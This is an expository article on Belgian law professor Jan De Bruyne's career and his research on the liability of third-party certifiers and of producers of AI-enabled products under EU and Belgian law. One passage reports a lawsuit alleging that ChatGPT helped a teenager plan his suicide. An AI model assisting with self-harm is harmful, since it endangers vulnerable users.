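# Jan De Bruyne: career and work on certification and AI liability

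## Education, university posts and present roles

Jan De Bruyne is a Belgian legal scholar who works on liability for harm caused by technology. He is professor of IT law at KU Leuven and heads the law faculty's Centre for IT & IP Law (CiTiP). He first became known for his doctoral thesis on third-party certifiers, independent bodies that attest that a product, service, person or piece of information meets set standards. Since then he has written mostly about when a product containing AI counts as defective and how a victim of harm involving AI can prove that somebody was at fault.

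### Some liability law

If a robot lawnmower runs over a guest's foot at a garden party, any claim falls under tort law, because the guest has no contract with the manufacturer and none with the host that would cover the injury. Tort law, also called extra-contractual liability, covers the duty to compensate someone for harm done outside any contract with them.

To claim against the host, the guest would probably rely on fault-based liability, which arises only if the defendant behaved wrongfully. *De regulering van artificiële intelligentie*, a set of lecture slides from about 2022 by De Bruyne, Boes and Van Gool, gives two ways to establish fault. The host may have broken a specific rule of conduct, such as a local ban on running mowers unattended. Or the host may have breached the general duty of care, for instance by leaving the mower on near barefoot people, in which case the harm must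 have been reasonably foreseeable. The guest could also claim against the manufacturer under strict liability, which does not depend on fault. The manufacturer must pay if the mower was less safe than people may legitimately expect and this defect caused the injury.

On either route, the guest normally bears the burden of proof and loses if a necessary fact stays unproved, even if the mower was defective. This burden is manageable with a garden rake, but the evidence about a machine that steers itself may be in software that only the manufacturer understands. The slides describe the burden in that case as "almost impossible", with a question mark. A legislator can lighten it with a rebuttable presumption, which means that the court takes a fact as true until the other side disproves it.

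Most tort law is national, and the EU usually changes it by directive, which obliges every member state to reach a certain result by a deadline. Each national parliament then passes or amends a statute, and the courts apply that statute to the guest's claim. The statute's wording can differ from the directive's. The slides compare the EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive, which covers movable goods and electricity, with the Belgian statute that carries it out, which covers "every tangible movable good". The word "tangible" matters little for a lawnmower but could matter a great deal for the software inside it. An EU regulation, such as the AI Act of 2024, applies directly, without a national statute.

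### From Ghent to Leuven

De Bruyne earned a master's degree in political science at Ghent University in 2008 and a second master's, in law, in 2012. In October 2012 he became an assistant in comparative and private law at Ghent's law faculty, according to *Jan de Bruyne*, a speaker's biography from September 2021. Such posts in Belgium usually combine teaching with work on a doctorate. He defended his doctoral thesis in September 2018, and Kluwer Law International published it.

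While writing about certifiers, De Bruyne became interested in liability for damage that AI systems cause. He then worked on robots and tort law as a postdoctoral researcher at Ghent from October 2018 to October 2020. His research there still included certification. *Dr. Jan De Bruyne*, an author's note from those years, describes it as covering "AI, liability and certification".

Halfway through that post, in October 2019, he also started at KU Leuven as a postdoctoral researcher at CiTiP and a senior researcher at the Flemish Knowledge Centre for Data & Society. In November 2020 his title at CiTiP changed to research expert on tort law and AI. In February 2022 he added an assistant professorship at eLaw, the centre for law and digital technologies at Leiden University in the Netherlands. Universiteit Leiden's *Jan de Bruyne* lists this as 0.2 of a full-time post, or about one day a week.

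From this point, biographies of De Bruyne contradict one another, largely because publishers and conference organisers reuse old text. *Jan DE BRUYNE*, a profile from Singapore Management University, describes him as professor and head of CiTiP and, a little further on, as a research expert there "since November 2020", although he held these roles at different times.

De Bruyne's postdoctoral post at Ghent ended in October 2020, but the Ghent entry in the Flemish research register, researchportal.be's *Jan De Bruyne*, lists him in the department of private and business law until 30 September 2023. The title page of the slides from about 2022 lists a *voluntary* postdoctoral position at Ghent alongside his affiliations with CiTiP, the Knowledge Centre and Leiden. He therefore apparently kept an unpaid position at his old faculty for three years after the job ended.

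The date of his professorship at Leuven is less certain. MyData's *Jan De Bruyne*, a speaker's page for a 2023 conference on personal data, still lists him as a research expert at Leuven and assistant professor at Leiden. He became head of CiTiP on 1 January 2024, according to his KU Leuven entry on researchportal.be, also titled *Jan De Bruyne*. KU Leuven's notice for a February 2025 training day describes him as a professor of IT law. Autumn 2023 looks like the best estimate for the professorship, though two facts that point to it don't settle the date. His Ghent affiliation lapsed at the end of that September, and a project financed by the university's research fund began under his name at the start of the same month.

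Universiteit Leiden's English profile, *Jan de Bruyne*, also appears to be out of date. It still lists him as an assistant professor, with no end date, but it also describes him as a research expert at CiTiP, which dates the text to 2023 or earlier. The newest publications on the Dutch version are also from 2023. *Contributors* (Smuha, 2025), from a Cambridge University Press handbook, listed him in February 2025 as professor of IT law and head of CiTiP and did not mention Leiden. His Leiden post most likely ended at about the time he became head of CiTiP.

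His other current role at Leuven is at Leuven.AI, the university's institute for artificial intelligence. In 2026 its *Members* page listed him on the seven-person executive committee, under the law faculty and CiTiP. The committee also includes the computer scientist Luc De Raedt, who directs the institute, and the co-directors for research, education and policy.

### CiTiP and the Knowledge Centre

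CiTiP is a large unit for a law faculty. imec's *CiTiP* puts its staff at more than 85 researchers working on the legal and ethical aspects of IT and intellectual property. imec, a Leuven-based research organisation for microelectronics and digital technology, counts the centre among its own research groups. AI4Europe's *KU Leuven Centre for IT and IP law* describes the centre's focus as the "fundamental rethinking" of the legal framework as technology changes.

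The head of CiTiP is responsible for work on many subjects besides liability. In 2025 the centre announced blog posts by its researchers on gaps in EU guidance for AI-based medical devices, loopholes in the AI Act's ban on predicting crime from personal profiles, and whether ethical hacking remains safe under Belgium's new cybersecurity law.

According to Computable, a Belgian IT magazine, research groups from KU Leuven, Ghent University and the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB) set up the Knowledge Centre for Data & Society under the Flemish government's AI plan to gather knowledge about the ethical, social and legal sides of AI and share it with companies, politicians and citizens. Peggy Valcke, a professor of law and technology at Leuven, co-directed it from 2019 to 2023. De Bruyne joined in its first year, and in 2021 he, Valcke and several CiTiP colleagues wrote two guides for it. One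 compares ethical principles for AI with legal rules to see which principles the law supports, and the other covers AI and data protection.

The more recent output of the Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij is also practical. In August 2026, after the EU moved several of the AI Act's deadlines, the centre issued *brAInfood*, a timeline that shows organisations when each duty starts to apply to them. For *Geef je AI-principes een ruggengraat*, it worked with UNESCO's AI ethics team and the Flemish government's AI experts on a shared approach to governing AI in the Flemish administration. CiTiP still supplies people for this work, and in May 2025 it advertised for a junior researcher at the centre to work on the legal and ethical challenges of AI.

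### Teaching

De Bruyne has lectured on electronic contracts since 2019, in Leuven's master's programme in intellectual property and ICT law. KU Leuven's *Electronic Contracts Law* describes a short three-credit course taught in English on the Brussels campus. Students learn which law governs a contract concluded online, how an electronic signature works as evidence, what consumer law requires, and how to draft an IT contract. Two of the topics, third-party certification and the effect of AI and smart contracts (agreements that software carries out automatically), come from his research. The exam is open-book and includes drafting and reviewing contracts.

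He teaches liability mainly to professionals. He was already a lecturer in the executive programme on law and AI at ULiège, the French-speaking university of Liège, in 2021–2022. ULiège's *Block 2 : The law of AI* lists him again for 2026–2027, as one of twenty lecturers who share 28 hours of classes. In the Brussels School of Competition's 2024–2025 programme, he taught the liability module on 17 January 2025 with Andrea Bertolini and Mark Beamish, between a class on the AI Act and one on data protection (BSC, 2024).

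A few weeks later he taught the liability session of a one-day course in Bruges for developers, lawyers and public officials. The session outline in KU Leuven's *Navigating the EU AI Act* starts from the premise that AI "will inevitably cause damage", with accidents involving self-driving vehicles as the example. It then stresses that national law remains important and concentrates on procedure, namely who must disclose evidence and what a court may presume.

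Leuven also runs a summer school on the law, ethics and policy of AI, which the legal scholar and philosopher Nathalie Smuha coordinates. Its fifth edition ran from 30 June to 9 July 2025, and Juraboard, a University of Hamburg blog for legal researchers, advertised it to doctoral students and more senior academics from any discipline. Smuha edited the handbook that grew out of the school. De Bruyne and his CiTiP colleague Wannes Ooms wrote its chapter *Tort Liability and Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

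### Research projects

Smuha's handbook describes De Bruyne as principal investigator of "many projects" on the legal and ethical aspects of technology. In spring 2024, his Leuven entry in the research register gave a total of eleven projects. Five of the ten it listed received funding from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, and only two had private law in their titles.

One of those two is Private Law and AI/Data Regulation (PLAIDAR), which began on 1 September 2023 with money from BOF, the fund Flemish universities use to finance their own research. Private law governs dealings between people and companies, including contracts and compensation. AI and data regulation mostly consists of public duties that authorities enforce. The lawnmower example involves both, because if breaking a specific legal rule counts as fault, each new duty the AI Act places on a company may also give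 victims a ground to sue it. De Bruyne and his co-authors had flagged this link in their slides from about 2022, which list the AI Act, then still a proposal, under the heading of fault.

The other, which started in October 2023, deals with product liability for damage that AI causes "as a result of a lack of information". A product can be unsafe because its maker didn't tell the user enough about it. For example, a driver who doesn't know that a lane-keeping system struggles in heavy rain may rely on it in those conditions.

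The Horizon Europe projects differ in that lawyers typically join large groups of engineers and scientists. HEREDITARY, which began in January 2024, combines different kinds of health data to study how the gut and the brain interact. In July 2025 Elisabetta Biasin spoke for CiTiP on a podcast about the project, discussing how trustworthy AI could change brain research. Other projects on the list concern livestock tracking, AI that runs on local devices, and large trials of how far people can trust AI in critical fields. The register gives titles, dates and funders but does not separate De Bruyne's own research from that of the people he supervises, so it is better evidence of his management role than of his writing.

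The register's publication counts need similar care. The Ghent entry has 73 items, and the Leuven entry has 30, including at least two works listed twice. The Ghent list includes chapters on autonomous weapons, smart home assistants and the labour market, each with other authors named before him. Leiden's list omits those chapters and has him as editor of the books on AI published in the same years, which suggests that Ghent also credits him with chapters he edited. He edited one of these books, *Artificiële intelligentie en maatschappij* (2021), on AI and society at large, with Nicolas Bouteca, and another, a legal collection, with Cedric Vanleenhove.

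### Fellowships and public advice

De Bruyne's first post was in comparative law. During his doctorate he was a visiting fellow at Oxford's Institute of European and Comparative Law and at Cambridge's Center for European Legal Studies. He has also held visiting fellowships in Australia, at the TC Beirne School of Law in Brisbane and the ANU Law School in Canberra. In Europe, he has held a Van Calker fellowship at the Swiss Institute of Comparative Law and a fellowship at the European New School of Digital Studies.

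The details of his advisory work are less clear. According to the Singapore profile, he was "involved in the adoption" of UNESCO's non-binding 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. UNESCO's member states adopt such texts, so an outside scholar's part could have ranged from drafting to answering a consultation. The profile also mentions expert work for "several national and supranational institutions" without naming them.

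He also explains liability to the public. In October 2025 the Belgian newspaper *De Morgen* interviewed him and Rob Heyman about the lawsuit that the parents of Adam Raine, an American sixteen-year-old, had brought against OpenAI. Their son had died by suicide after sharing suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT, and they alleged that the chatbot had helped him plan it.

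## Doctoral work on the liability of certifiers

De Bruyne's doctoral thesis is about people who rely on a certificate that someone else ordered and paid for. A cargo owner puts goods on a certified ship without inspecting the hull. An investor buys a bond because an agency has rated it highly, and a patient receives an implant she cannot test. If the certificate is wrong, they bear the loss, but the certifier's contract is with the shipowner, the bond issuer or the manufacturer.

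The book version, *Third-Party Certifiers* (2019), covers finance, transport, products and medical devices, and compares the law of several European countries, Australia and the United States. According to researchportal.be, the thesis's subtitle describes a search for "legal mechanisms to increase the accuracy and reliability of certification". De Bruyne therefore treats compensation partly as a way to improve certification, and argues that the risk of being sued will make certifiers do better work. He set out much of the argument in articles on particular kinds of certifier.

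Ship classification is the oldest of the three certification systems De Bruyne studied most. Classification societies such as Lloyd's Register and Bureau Veritas write technical rules for a ship's hull and structure, survey ships against them and issue a "class certificate". He explains in *Tort Law and the Regulation of Classification Societies* that insurers, charterers and cargo owners use this certificate instead of checking the ship themselves. The shipowner pays for the certificate and can "class hop" to a cheaper or more lenient society. The *Erika* had a valid class certificate when it sank in 1999 and polluted the French coast.

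Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay. De Bruyne (2015) writes in *How the Threat of Holding Credit Rating Agencies Liable…* that issuers of securities provide roughly 90% of the agencies' revenue. Investors who sued after the 2008 financial crisis alleged that agencies had also helped to design securities that would earn a top rating, for a fee that depended on the deal closing with that rating.

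For medical devices, the certifier is a notified body, which an EU state designates to check products against EU safety law. The manufacturer chooses and pays it.

### What a certifier owes

A certificate can turn out to be wrong even though the certifier did its job properly. Belgian contract law deals with this by distinguishing an obligation of result, which a party breaches if it doesn't achieve the promised result, from an obligation of means, which requires only reasonable care and skill. The type of obligation also determines what the client must prove. Under an obligation of means, a shipowner has to show that the classification society was less careful than a reasonable one would have been.

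*Contractual Liability of Classification Societies in Belgium* (De Bruyne, 2016) examines a case about a ship called the *Dune*, in which the Antwerp Court of Appeal treated the survey as an obligation of means. The classification society still lost because it had issued the certificate before finishing the necessary preparatory work. The court refused to make it pay for the repairs the ship needed and instead awarded €35,000 as a fair estimate of the loss. A class certificate describes the ship on the day of the survey, and the owner remains responsible for keeping it seaworthy afterwards.

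Ratings are harder to judge because they are forecasts, and a borrower with an excellent rating may default through bad luck. De Bruyne's main example of a rating that breached the agency's duty is the Australian *Bathurst* case, which he describes in *Liability of credit rating agencies* (2016). Local councils in New South Wales had lost money on complex notes that the bank ABN Amro had created and the agency S&P had rated AAA, its highest rating. The court examined whether S&P had reasonable grounds for that rating and did not try to work out the correct one.

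S&P had none. It had used ABN Amro's model and accepted the bank's figure of 15% for volatility, a measure of how much market values move. S&P could easily have calculated the figure itself and would have got about 28%. The court found failures that "no reasonable ratings agency" could have committed with due care, and an appeal court upheld the decision in 2014.

De Bruyne uses *Bathurst* to answer Gregory Husisian, an American author who argued in 1990 that judges lack the expertise to tell a careless rating from an unlucky one. But the case is a favourable example for him, because relying on an unchecked number from the seller is much easier to condemn than making a debatable assumption in a model the agency built itself.

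### What stops an outsider from claiming

The owner of the *Dune* could sue under a contract, but a cargo owner or investor usually has to sue in tort and show that the certifier owed them a duty.

English courts impose a duty of care only if the harm was foreseeable, the parties' relationship was close enough, and a duty would be "fair, just and reasonable". In the *Marc Rich* case, the House of Lords refused to impose one on a classification society. As De Bruyne recounts, the judges reasoned that the society worked for the collective safety of lives and ships, and that a duty would add a layer of insurance and invite more claims. A claimant with a physical injury has better prospects. In *Perrett v Collins*, which concerned a private body that certified aircraft, the court set such policy arguments aside.

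The Dutch Supreme Court reached a similar result in 2004, for a different reason. The *Linda*, an inland vessel with a corroded bottom, had capsized a year after receiving its safety certificate and damaged a dredging installation, whose owner sued the classification society and the Dutch state. The court rejected both claims because the inspection rules existed to keep shipping safe and did not protect this owner's financial interests, so the claims would have failed even if the inspection had been careless.

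An investor must also prove causation, which usually requires showing that the rating influenced the decision to buy and that it was reasonable to rely on it. One American court told an experienced banker that he should have done "his own homework". In *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank v Morgan Stanley*, another accepted that even sophisticated investors could rely on agencies, because the agencies had seen confidential information.

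American rating agencies also had a constitutional defence, claiming that their ratings were opinions, "the world's shortest editorials", and had the free-speech protection of the press. Where that defence applies in full, the plaintiff must prove that the agency knew the rating was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. De Bruyne shows that courts narrowed the defence after 2008. It may not cover a rating sold to a small group of investors, or one for a product that the agency helped to design. He later examined whether classification societies could use the same defence in *Third-party liability for flawed class certificates*.

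Agencies also use disclaimers to tell investors not to rely on ratings. This defence failed for S&P in *Bathurst* because issuers pay for ratings so that investors will rely on them.

Classification societies have a stronger defence in state immunity, the rule that one country's courts do not judge another country's sovereign acts. They issue class certificates and also carry out compulsory safety inspections for flag states, the countries where ships are registered. When the *Sundancer* sank, American courts held that immunity covered the society's work for the Bahamas but not its private classification work.

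Later courts distinguished less sharply between private and public certificates. After the *Al-Salam Boccaccio 98* sank in the Red Sea, victims' families sued the Italian classification society RINA in Genoa for $132 million. The court granted immunity in 2012 and called the distinction arbitrary, since a ship needs both certificates to sail. In *LG v Rina* (2020), another claim over the same sinking, the EU Court of Justice took a narrower view, holding that immunity does not block such a suit unless the society exercised genuine public powers. That ruling came after De Bruyne's article and weakens one of the obstacles he describes, at least in EU courts.

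### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with low-grade industrial silicone instead of medical silicone. Its notified body was the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. Elisabeth Schmitt had PIP implants fitted in Germany in 2008, two years before the fraud came to light, according to Bristows' *Case Analysis* (2017).

Schmitt had no contract with TÜV, so she sued in tort for about $43,000 and for any future injuries. She argued that TÜV had not properly audited PIP's quality system or examined the implants' design. On causation, she argued that an adequate review would have taken the implants off the market much earlier, according to FDAnews' *European Court to Consider Whether NBs are Liable on Failed Devices*. A court in Frankenthal dismissed the claim in 2013 because it saw no breach of duty, and an appeal court agreed. In April 2015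 Germany's Federal Court of Justice referred the case to the EU Court of Justice, as CMS's *PIP case ECJ clarifies scope of notified body's responsibilities under MDD* describes.

On 16 February 2017, the EU court held that a notified body's role under the medical-devices directive is to protect the end users of devices, a point central to Palmer and Campbell's *Defective medical devices* (2017). This removes the objection that defeated the claim over the *Linda*, because the device rules protect patients' health. But whether Schmitt could claim compensation remained a matter for German law. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EU Court Ruling raises questions regarding Notified Body liability* (2017), national law may set the conditions as long as it respects the EU principles of equivalence and effectiveness. It therefore may not treat these claims worse than similar domestic ones or make them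 practically impossible.

The ruling also held that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if it has evidence that a device may not comply with the rules, it must take all necessary steps to find out. That standard makes a fraud case difficult, since a manufacturer that hides its silicone purchases well may leave no evidence to trigger the duty. In June 2017 the German court dismissed Schmitt's claim.

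French courts were less consistent. A commercial court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013. According to CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision*, PIP's deception did not excuse the certifier, because a thorough inspection could have uncovered it. But De Bruyne's 2016 article *Liability in the Medical Sector* reported that rulings in both France and Germany had denied patients compensation. Three years later, *Regulating Certification Bodies in the Field of Medical Devices* described French and German judgments as diverging.

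Where a patient sues therefore matters a good deal, and *Liability in the Medical Sector* discusses this choice at length. A patient can always sue a certifier where it is based. She can sue elsewhere only if the harmful event or the damage occurred there, and courts may struggle to decide where either occurred when the factory is in France, the certifier is in Germany and the clinic is in another country.

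In that article, published before the EU ruling, De Bruyne argues that the threat of liability "seems the most effective way" to obtain reliable certificates and keep unsafe devices off the market. De Bruyne and Vanleenhove (2020) returned to the liability of notified bodies after the ruling, in *The European Court of Justice's judgment in the PIP breast implant case*. The judgment only partly supports his position. It confirms that certification should protect patients, but a certifier's incentive to be careful still depends on which country's law applies.

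### Would more liability improve certificates?

His argument comes from the economic analysis of tort law. Suppose an extra day of inspection costs €2,000 and prevents an expected loss of €10,000. The certifier has a financial reason to spend the extra day only if it would have to pay for that loss.

Investors often can't see how much work went into a rating, and some errors are never discovered, so an agency may earn more by doing less work. De Bruyne adds that one agency can check a borrower far more cheaply than thousands of investors can. If the agency faced liability, it would also charge more to borrowers who supplied poor information, giving them a reason to improve it.

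The agencies reply that their reputation already keeps them honest. De Bruyne points out that reputation did not keep them honest before 2008, and that financial rules forced many investors to use ratings whatever they thought of them. He also finds the rival reforms unconvincing. The US Congress did not adopt a plan for a public board to assign agencies to issuers, and a plan for a European agency failed because its backers could not raise €300 million.

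De Bruyne has weaker support for the empirical claim that liability changes behaviour. He admits that several studies found less deterrence than the theory predicts. His best evidence for deterrence is Zabinski and Black's work on American hospitals, where preventable harm to patients rose after states capped the damages that hospitals and doctors could owe. He also argues that certifiers should respond to liability more than drivers do, because certifiers are professional businesses that weigh costs, while drivers already have their own safety to worry about.

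That is plausible, but a hospital directly treats the people it might injure and a certifier doesn't. The evidence from certifiers is ambiguous. After *Bathurst*, the share prices of Moody's and S&P's parent company fell, and Moody's added a clause for Australia to a contract with a Belgian company. De Bruyne cites the clause as proof that the ruling influenced agencies. It did, but the clause limits the document to professional "wholesale" clients and warns that small investors should not rely on the rating. Moody's was trying to reduce the number of people who could sue it, which is different from rating more carefully.

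Critics of liability also worry that certifiers could face an unlimited number of claims. De Bruyne replies that every claimant must still prove fault, loss and causation, and that courts can restrict the group to whom a certifier owes a duty. In *Bathurst*, the group was limited to potential buyers of at least $500,000 of notes, from a total issue of $40 million.

Cost is another worry. Husisian expected agencies to spend money on records that would look good in court without improving the ratings. He also thought that agencies would pass insurance costs on through equal subscription fees, so that small investors would subsidise large ones, who are more likely to sue. De Bruyne answers that EU and American law already require extensive records, and that subscriptions now provide little of the agencies' income. His reply on records is the weaker one, since an agency that expects lawsuits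 may well document more than the regulator requires.

One objection to holding certifiers liable is that they will withdraw, as rating agencies did in 2010. That year the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American law passed in response to the financial crisis, exposed agencies to liability as experts if an issuer included their rating in its official documents. The agencies refused permission, and the market for securities backed by loans froze. In July 2011 a committee of the House of Representatives approved removing the new liability. De Bruyne reports this episode himself and answers that lawmakers should design liability better, perhaps with a cap, and stop debating whether to have it at all. A cap might keep agencies in business, but if it is too low it also removes much of the deterrence he wants.

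The EU chose a cautious version in 2013. An investor can claim only if an agency broke listed rules intentionally or through gross negligence, and must show that the breach affected the rating. Agencies may also limit their liability by contract, within reasonable bounds. De Bruyne agrees with excluding claims for simple negligence, given how much judgment a rating involves. He criticises the high threshold of proof and the reliance on national law to define basic terms.

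### Why ships are different

De Bruyne also compared the two industries directly in *Certifiers in maritime safety and in capital markets*, which researchportal.be credits to him and Massimiliano Musi. Its subtitle is about whether identical problems call for similar solutions. researchportal.be also lists Musi as co-author of another piece on classification societies, but De Bruyne cites it as his chapter in a 2015 book that Musi edited.

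The main difference is that the societies have both a private and a public role. A society that surveys a ship for its owner may also inspect it for the flag state, and the owner pays for both. If the society demands expensive safety improvements in its public role, it risks losing a private client. De Bruyne does not think this conflict of interest always corrupts the result. Bureau Veritas, for example, earned €4.55 billion in 2016, so a single shipowner has little influence over it. He is concerned that the threat of liability is weakest when a society does safety work for the state, because courts are then less willing to find a duty towards outsiders and may grant immunity.

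EU law doesn't fill the gap. A 2009 directive lets a flag state recover money from a society when the state has had to compensate a victim, but it gives the victim no claim against the society.

In the short term, De Bruyne suggests limiting immunity, having societies review one another's work, or reversing the burden of proof so that the society must show it was careful. In the longer term, flag states could pay for public inspections themselves, or societies could have to choose between public and private work. Separating the roles would deal with the cause of the problem, but states delegated the inspections because the societies had the technical knowledge.

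### From ships to AI

De Bruyne brought his two subjects together in a 2023 chapter, "Third-Party Certification and Artificial Intelligence", a year before the EU adopted the AI Act. The Act requires independent certifiers, called notified bodies, to check only some high-risk systems. Providers of most high-risk systems outside regulated products, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, assess their own systems. A notified body must generally check a high-risk biometric system, such as facial recognition, if recognised EU standards do not exist or the provider has not fully applied them. A provider that has fully applied them may assess its own system instead. AI in a medical device goes to a notified body when the rules for that device require it. Deadlines moved in 2026, so some of these checks start later than originally planned.

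A patient harmed by certified diagnostic software would be in a similar legal position to Schmitt. The patient would have no contract with the notified body, and whether she could claim would depend on national law. An applicant rejected by biased hiring software would normally have no certifier to sue. The Act also requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless a state assumes the liability. This makes one large claim less likely to bankrupt them, but it preserves the incentive De Bruyne cares about only if insurers charge careless certifiers more.

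## Work on defective products that contain AI

Certification doesn't prevent every accident, and victims usually look first at the company that made the product. De Bruyne began studying producers' liability through self-driving cars.

### Self-driving cars

In 2017 he and Jochen Tanghe published "Liability for Damage Caused by Autonomous Vehicles" in the *Journal of European Tort Law*, an article on when the user or the producer would have to pay under Belgian law. Forecasters at the time expected fully driverless cars in five to twenty years. De Bruyne and Tanghe expected these cars to make traffic much safer but not to end accidents, because they would share the road with ordinary cars for a long time and because their software had flaws.

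Since the 1990s, Belgian law has required the insurer of a motor vehicle involved in an accident to compensate injured pedestrians, cyclists and passengers, almost regardless of fault, but the rule does not cover drivers. A claim against the manufacturer therefore matters most to them, because a driver whose car steers itself into a wall may have done nothing wrong and have no other driver to blame. De Bruyne and Werbrouck wrote in *Merging self-driving cars with the Law* that product liability will probably become more important as drivers' mistakes cause fewer crashes.

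De Bruyne also looked at crashes that involve more than one country. Some EU states have joined the Hague conventions on traffic accidents (1971) and product liability (1973), while others apply the EU's own rules on which country's law governs a claim. He thought that the EU's rules were adequate for self-driving cars, but that the conventions hindered uniform treatment.

A volume on autonomous vehicles followed in 2020. He returned to the subject with three colleagues in *Autonomous Vehicles and Civil Liability in Belgium* (Dheu, De Bruyne and colleagues, 2024). They observed that Belgium still had no special liability regime for these vehicles, so victims would have to rely on existing law.

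By then he had moved on from cars to AI in general. He and Cedric Vanleenhove edited *Artificial Intelligence and the Law*, which Intersentia published in 2021 and again in 2023, and he wrote its chapter on tort law with Elias Van Gool and Thomas Gils. In his writing on product liability, he often discusses whether software is a product and what makes an AI system defective.

### Is software a product?

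The Belgian rules that implement the 1985 Product Liability Directive (PLD) cover only tangible goods, and software, as a set of data and instructions, is intangible. A software company could therefore argue that it supplies a service and that strict liability doesn't apply to it. When De Bruyne and Wannes Ooms wrote *Tort Liability and Artificial Intelligence*, neither Belgium's Court of Cassation nor the EU Court of Justice had settled the question.

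Whether software is itself a product hardly matters for a self-driving car, because the car is tangible and the software is one of its components. If the software fails, the car may be defective. *brAInfood6* (2021), a brief on self-driving cars, takes the same view, and the reasoning also applies to a surgical robot or a robot vacuum cleaner.

Software sold separately is the difficult case. Suppose two hospitals use the same program to read scans, but one bought it inside a scanner and the other subscribes to it through a web browser. If the program makes the same mistake in both places, the first hospital's patient can sue the maker of the scanner, but the second hospital's patient may have no product to sue over under the old Belgian rule.

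The new PLD, adopted in 2024, removes this difference. Article 4 lists software as a product, and the preamble makes clear that this includes software used through the cloud. De Bruyne and Ooms called the inclusion of software "rather surprising, yet essential".

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, such as code a volunteer publishes for free, to avoid discouraging research and innovation. The exemption generally doesn't cover a company that supplies an app in exchange for personal data, unless the company uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

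Information is still not a product, which could cause problems for AI. In 2021 the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case about an Austrian newspaper that had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The court held that bad advice does not make a newspaper a defective product. A diagnosis produced by an AI program is also information, but the program itself is now a product, so a court would probably examine whether the program was safe enough rather than treat its answer like a newspaper column.

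American courts face a similar question about whether ChatGPT counts as a product. Adam Raine's parents pleaded strict product liability as well as negligence in their lawsuit against OpenAI, which was the subject of De Bruyne's 2025 interview in *De Morgen*. The strict liability claims can succeed only if the chatbot is a product.

### When is an AI system defective?

Under the 1985 directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people may legitimately expect in all the circumstances. Courts consider the expectations of the general public or of the product's intended users, so one unusually anxious passenger can't raise the standard for a car. They also look at how the producer presented the product, how people could be expected to use it and when it came onto the market. This differs from the risk-utility test, common in American law, which weighs a design's dangers against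 its benefits and the cost of a safer alternative.

Presentation matters a lot for AI because manufacturers of self-driving cars and medical robots often advertise them as safer than the alternatives, which gives the public reason to expect more. Warnings can lower those expectations, but De Bruyne and Ooms note that it is unclear how technical they should be. Most people other than engineers would learn little from a forty-page list of the conditions in which a vision system fails.

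Their main complaint is that the test is very vague and leaves judges wide discretion. This is tolerable for kettles, because everybody knows how safe a kettle should be. People have no such shared experience of a new AI system, and it isn't obvious what to compare it with. Suppose dermatologists miss ten melanomas in a hundred and a program misses six. The program looks safer than the average doctor, but less so to a patient whose textbook melanoma it missed when any competent doctor would have spotted it. The law is unclear on whether the program's average or its failure in her case should count for more.

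Opacity causes a different problem. An engineer can take a failed brake apart and find the worn component, but an error in a neural network may not correspond to any identifiable part. If the system exchanges data with other products, the fault may be in one of them.

Systems that learn after sale pose an even harder problem, because they may start to behave in ways that nobody designed or predicted. De Bruyne and Ooms ask whether such a deviation is a defect. Even if it is, the producer may avoid liability through the state-of-the-art defence, which applies when scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

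Article 7 of the new directive keeps the expectations test and adds to the list of circumstances. Courts must now consider a product's ability to keep learning, the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it, and safety-related cybersecurity requirements. De Bruyne and Ooms had also questioned how far the old rules covered products with weak security, a doubt that the cybersecurity provision addresses. A product is also defective if it lacks the safety that EU or national law requires. This firmer standard was not in the 2022 proposal that De Bruyne and Ooms analysed. Producers get some protection because the existence of a better product or a later update does not by itself make a product defective.

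The longer list sets out what judges should consider, but not how much weight to give each factor. This vagueness is a problem for manufacturers as well as victims. According to *brAInfood6*, manufacturers of self-driving cars faced a high risk of liability because the public expects so much of the cars, and one option was to revise the concept of defect with innovation in mind. Both concerns can be justified at once, since a manufacturer may fear a demanding judge while the victim cannot obtain the evidence needed to convince one.

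### A wrong diagnosis

De Bruyne and Ooms mention an AI diagnostic tool that gives a wrong diagnosis without any obvious malfunction. Suppose a clinic uses such a tool to screen photographs of moles. It runs without crashing or displaying an error, but it rates a patient's melanoma as harmless, and the doctor sends her home. Another clinic finds the cancer ten months later.

Under the 1985 directive, the patient has to prove her damage, the defect and the causal link between them. In Belgium, she may first have to persuade the court that the program is a product. Her damage is the additional harm from the delay, since she would have had the cancer anyway. To prove causation, she has to show that a correct result would have led to earlier treatment and a better outcome.

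The defect is the hardest thing for the patient to prove. A missed melanoma isn't enough, because even a very good program misses some. She would want to know the program's error rates and whether its training photographs included skin like hers, but the producer has this information and the 1985 directive gives her no right to see it.

Courts could already make it a little easier for a claimant to prove a defect. In a 2017 case about a hepatitis B vaccine, the EU Court of Justice allowed national courts to infer a defect from serious, specific and consistent evidence, but ruled out automatic presumptions. One mistake by a program that is usually right would be weak evidence of a defect.

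The new directive leaves the burden of proof on her but lightens it. Under Article 9, she can ask the court to order the producer to disclose relevant evidence if she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The later diagnosis, the original photograph and a dermatologist's opinion that the melanoma was easy to recognise might be enough. The court could then order the producer to hand over test results for different skin types, complaints from other clinics, and a record of which version of the program the clinic was using. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it must protect trade secrets. It can also require the producer to present the evidence in an understandable form, rather than as several million lines of log files.

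Article 10 contains several rebuttable presumptions. If the producer fails to disclose what the court ordered, the court presumes that the program was defective. The court also presumes a defect if she shows that the program broke a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent this kind of harm, for instance because the producer skipped a test that medical-device law requires. An obvious malfunction also triggers the presumption, but that doesn't help her, because the program ran normally but was wrong.

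If the claimant proves the defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage when such a defect typically causes that kind of damage. For example, late treatment is a typical result of a program that overlooks melanomas.

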